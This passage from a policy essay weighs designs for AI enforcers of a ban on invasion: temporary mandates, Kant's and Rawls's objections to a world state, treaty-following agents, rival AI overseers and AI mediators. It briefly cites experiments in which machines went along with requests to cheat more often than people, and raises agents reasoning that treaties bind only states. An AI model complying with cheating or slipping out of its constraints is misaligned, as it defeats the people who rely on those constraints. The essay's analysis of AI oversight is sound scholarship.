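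Supporters have a good reply to part of this. The threat of war helps strong claimants, who often don't have the better claim. In the example, the claimant's 3 comes from its army and would be the same if it had no right to the province. Removing that threat would protect small states from extortion much more often than it would leave people trapped behind bad borders.

An enforced ban on invasion would make peaceful ways of changing borders much more important, and their record is poor. The League of Nations' founding treaty let the Assembly advise members to reconsider outdated treaties. Bolivia tried to use this in 1920 to reopen the treaty by which it had ceded its coast, but the League's jurists answered that only the parties could change it. Article 14 of the Charter lets the General Assembly recommend peaceful adjustments, but states may ignore the recommendation. Czechs and Slovaks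 divided their country peacefully in 1993 because both governments agreed. Sudan let the south vote on independence in 2011, but only after decades of civil war. A specification could require states to submit border claims to a court with power to award territory. Most governments would probably find that harder to accept than the ban on invasion.

### Losing the tolerated breach

Perfect enforcement would also prevent states from excusing a justified breach, as they did when India took Goa and when Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin. But states have also tolerated many breaches that they should not have. Fourteen years after Goa, Indonesia seized East Timor, another Portuguese colony, and the same reluctance to act protected it for 24 years. Tolerance depends as much on a state's allies as on the merits of its case. An open procedure for granting exceptions might do better. A panel could, for example,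 authorize a specific rescue operation for six months. But a panel can only grant exceptions that someone has thought to request, and governments in 1971 showed no sign that they would have voted to let India intervene in East Pakistan.

Amending a rule that turns out badly is too slow for an emergency and works only if those who benefit from the rule agree. A temporary mandate looks more promising. Forethought suggests that its watchmen might switch themselves off after people had settled every reachable star system. On Earth, the founders could set a term of, say, twenty years.

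If the mandate lapsed at the end of its term unless the major powers renewed it, any one of them could end it, as Russia ended the UN observer mission in Georgia in 2009 by vetoing its extension. If it continued until they all agreed to stop it, any one of them could keep it running, as three permanent members could have done with the authorisation for Libya. An expiry date would also give states a reason to prepare secretly for when they could use force again. A lapse would be safer if the watchman gradually handed over its role to other institutions, but those institutions would have to exist by then.

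### Kant, Rawls and the world state

John Rawls took his objection to world government from Immanuel Kant. *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* quotes a passage in which Kant prefers separate states, even with the danger of war, to a single power that overgrows the rest. Kant wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory expands, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and finally decays into anarchy.

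In Kant's argument, a universal monarchy collapses into anarchy because no ruler can govern effectively over such distances. An AI enforcer that could watch every border and act within minutes would not weaken with distance. A despotism that relied on it might therefore never collapse into anarchy, and so might never end.

Scholars disagree about how far Kant's objection went. On the usual reading, which Rawls followed, Kant wanted only a voluntary league and rejected a world federation as dangerous and unrealistic. Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that Kant defended the league as a first step and kept a world federation as his ideal, provided states joined freely. On her reading, Kant would have objected less to a watchman that all states had agreed to than to one that a single power imposed.

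But even the agreed version would reverse Kant's sequence. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* explains that he expected peace to follow once law governed every kind of conflict between people, and did not treat peace as the direct goal. The watchman would suppress the fighting first and leave most of the law for later.

Rawls's fear of constant revolts by peoples seeking independence applies less to a body that only keeps the peace, because such a body would not tax anyone, impose a religion or choose a school curriculum. Those who wanted independence from their own state would still have a quarrel with its government. But the system would block some of them from getting their neighbours' help, and they could neither vote it out nor defeat it.

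People can reject a world state without defending the present order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* notes that most liberal theorists want stronger global institutions, and it quotes Rawls on the existing order's "extreme injustices, crippling poverty, and inequalities". Roberts, in *War and Peace in The Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls's views on force make more sense alongside Kant's hope for a transformed international system than alongside theories that take conflict between nation states for granted. An AI enforcer that froze the present order would serve neither the hope for stronger institutions nor Kant's hope for a transformed system.

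A body confined to peacekeeping therefore avoids the objection to uniform rule, but it is still open to the objection that nobody can check its power. Forethought nearly concedes this, saying that it would not trust any government today with the necessary surveillance and would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only a narrow code. Those guarantees would also have to cover the amendment procedure, because whoever controlled it could widen the code.

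### Designs with less power

*Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that would refuse orders that breach a designated treaty. It presents them as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise hard to break later. Before accepting a task, an agent would look for treaty provisions that the task might violate, consider how to interpret them, and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance exceeded an agreed level. An army that relied on such agents for planning and supply would struggle to carry out an invasion that breached the treaty. The article focuses on new treaties about AI but suggests that the method could extend to others, including alliance guarantees.

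Treaty-following agents would help most with deniable breaches. People who receive an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution, while an agent built only for loyalty would not. In experiments that the article cites, machines went along with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Treaty-following agents would restore some of that human resistance. They would also make it harder for ambitious officers to seize an island without orders. States could keep more of their secrets, because rivals would inspect the agents' design instead of tracking everything they do.

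States might try to disown what their AI agents did. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses, because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" over those operations. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state would meet this test for its agents, since it gives them instructions and can cut off their computing power. A treaty could also say expressly that states are responsible for what their agents do, which would close a loophole for agents that might reason that treaties bind only states.

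As the invasion of Ukraine shows, a government may be willing to break the law openly. The design would not stop such a government from withdrawing from the treaty, replacing its agents with obedient ones or using human soldiers. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves the rules on withdrawal for later work. A long notice period would help only if the old agents were too deeply embedded to replace quickly. The agents also would not protect anyone from a state that had never signed the treaty. The same weakness preserves the safety valve, since a government could still decide to break the rule and accept the consequences.

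Two enforcers watching each other would address the mistrust that defeated the Baruch Plan. In one version in the night-watchman post, a Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, and an American one would oversee everybody else. Neither power could shield its own invasions, as the Soviet Union did over Hungary and the United States over Grenada. But each would be overseen by a system its main rival had built, and most non-aligned countries would be under American supervision without having chosen it. If the two systems disagreed, they would deadlock, much as the Security Council did during the Cold War, or fight. A commenter preferred giving watchmen separate territories and letting people choose among them by moving. That would reduce clashes but come close to the Cold War spheres of influence, in which each superpower claimed the right to intervene near home.

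Another option is to divide the watchman's work among three systems. One would decide what to do, a second would check that the decision was within the mandate, and a third would act. If an independent body could have stopped the Libya operation when it went beyond protecting civilians, Russia and China would have had less to complain about. Dividing the work would not fix a bad mandate, since all three systems would follow the same specification and exceptions. They might also share hidden faults if one company had trained them. Forethought considers building its watchmen in very different ways for this reason, but notes that more designs raise the chance that at least one is flawed. If all the systems had to approve an action, one flawed system would more often block a needed action than cause a wrongful attack.

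In the most modest design, the AI would only inform and persuade. It could tell both sides what the other's army was doing and suggest terms both might accept. This would address wars that begin by mistake, including seizures whose planners wrongly expect the victim to give way. One reader of the post suggested AI inspectors that look for a single kind of weapon, write a report and then forget everything else they saw. Such inspectors might have eased the Soviet fear of foreign inspectors in 1946. Another reader replied that nobody would believe the inspectors would forget without proof, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes.

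A mediator, unlike an enforcer, would have no coercive power to abuse, but any state could ignore it. Small states would be about as exposed to a determined neighbour as they are now. Russia's government received many warnings and offers before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and better ones might not have changed its mind.
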